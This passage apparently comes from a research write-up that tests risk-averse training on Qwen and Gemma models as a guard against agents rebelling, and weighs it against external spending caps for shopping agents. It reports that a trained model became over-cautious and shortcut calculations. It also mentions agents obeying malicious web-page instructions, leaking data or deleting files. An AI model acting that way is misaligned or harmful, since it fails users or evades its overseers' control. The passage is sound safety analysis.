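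A high cooperation rate also doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended attitude. In one medium-stakes question, the safe option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000, while the risky one has a 22% chance of the same loss and a much larger possible gain. At λ = 0.01, that loss has a disutility of exp(700), which outweighs everything else. A model could therefore answer correctly by choosing the option with the smaller chance of loss, without weighing the gains.

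Something like this seems to have happened to Gemma-4-31B, which showed signs of over-caution after training. One set of questions tests whether a model picks a good gamble over an option that mainly attracts excessively risk-averse agents. The untrained model chose correctly 82% of the time, but the trained version with the highest cooperation rate did so only 62% of the time. This score is slightly ambiguous, because a risk-neutral agent would make the same mistake on at least one of the questions. But the trained model was also too cautious on every question in a separate set of gambles close to the point of indifference, where it answered without doing the calculation. By contrast, SFT and tie training raised the score on the first set to about 97% or more.

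The attitude carried over well from money to computing time in the Gemma models. It had much less effect on choices about lives saved or a user's money. The smaller effect on choices about a user's money may be a success, since the constitution tells the model to follow the user's attitude in those choices.

General ability barely changed, but all four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The researchers also trained each model on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, to measure how much of the change came from this style of training alone.

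| Model | Preferred the earlier reward, before training | After risk-averse training (average of 12) | After training on the unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, about half or more of the increase in impatience also appears with the unrelated character. On the Gemma models, nearly all of it seems to come from the content about risk. This side effect matters for the proposal because delaying payment costs more when agents are impatient. For work that people could evaluate only after five years, an agent that discounted the future at 50% a year would want about $3,000, compared with $633 at 10% a year.

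Every choice in these tests was hypothetical, and most came with stated probabilities. If an agent had a real opportunity to rebel, it would have to judge its own chances. So the experiments support further work on the idea but don't yet justify relying on it.

### Spending caps outside the model

Changing a model's preferences protects people only if the change holds, whereas a limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on its preferences. Suppose a household gives a shopping agent a prepaid card with $200 on it and no other way to pay. The payment system declines any charge above the remaining balance, so the agent can't spend more than $200 even if it is reckless, has misread the request or is following a malicious instruction from a web page.

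This is an anytime constraint on spending, but the payment system enforces it, so the guarantee does not depend on the outcomes listed in the agent's model. It also limits losses from mistakes that no attitude to risk would prevent. If a shop's confirmation page fails to load, an agent may order the same $40 item again and again. Even a very risk-averse agent would do this, because its own count shows only one purchase. A hundred attempts would cost $4,000 without the cap, but the cap makes every attempt after the fifth fail.

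The effect of a spending cap depends on its terms. A maximum of $50 per payment doesn't limit the total, since a hundred payments can come to $5,000. A limit of $200 a month allows $2,400 a year, and ten agents with a card each can spend $2,000 a month between them. If refunds go back onto the card, the cap limits net spending, and the agent can keep buying and returning goods indefinitely.

A cap on payments also doesn't limit what the agent can commit the household to pay. The agent could sign a two-year contract at $30 a month, and the first payment would go through. The household would then be liable for $720 in total, even if the card declined every later payment. An agent that counted only the money on the card would underestimate this loss, much like the assistant that ignored losses beyond its remaining budget.

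Other harms may put little or no charge on the card. The agent could send the household's address to a fraudster, delete a folder of photographs or buy a cheap ticket for the wrong day. On the airport trip, a cap on the fare doesn't keep the journey under 90 minutes, and a tight cap could rule out the only taxi that would get there in time.

Similar barriers are possible for some of these harms. The designer can deny the agent access to the photographs, or require a person to sign any contract. But a payment system can't catch a misleading message to a friend by checking a balance, so the household still depends on the model's behavior to avoid that harm.
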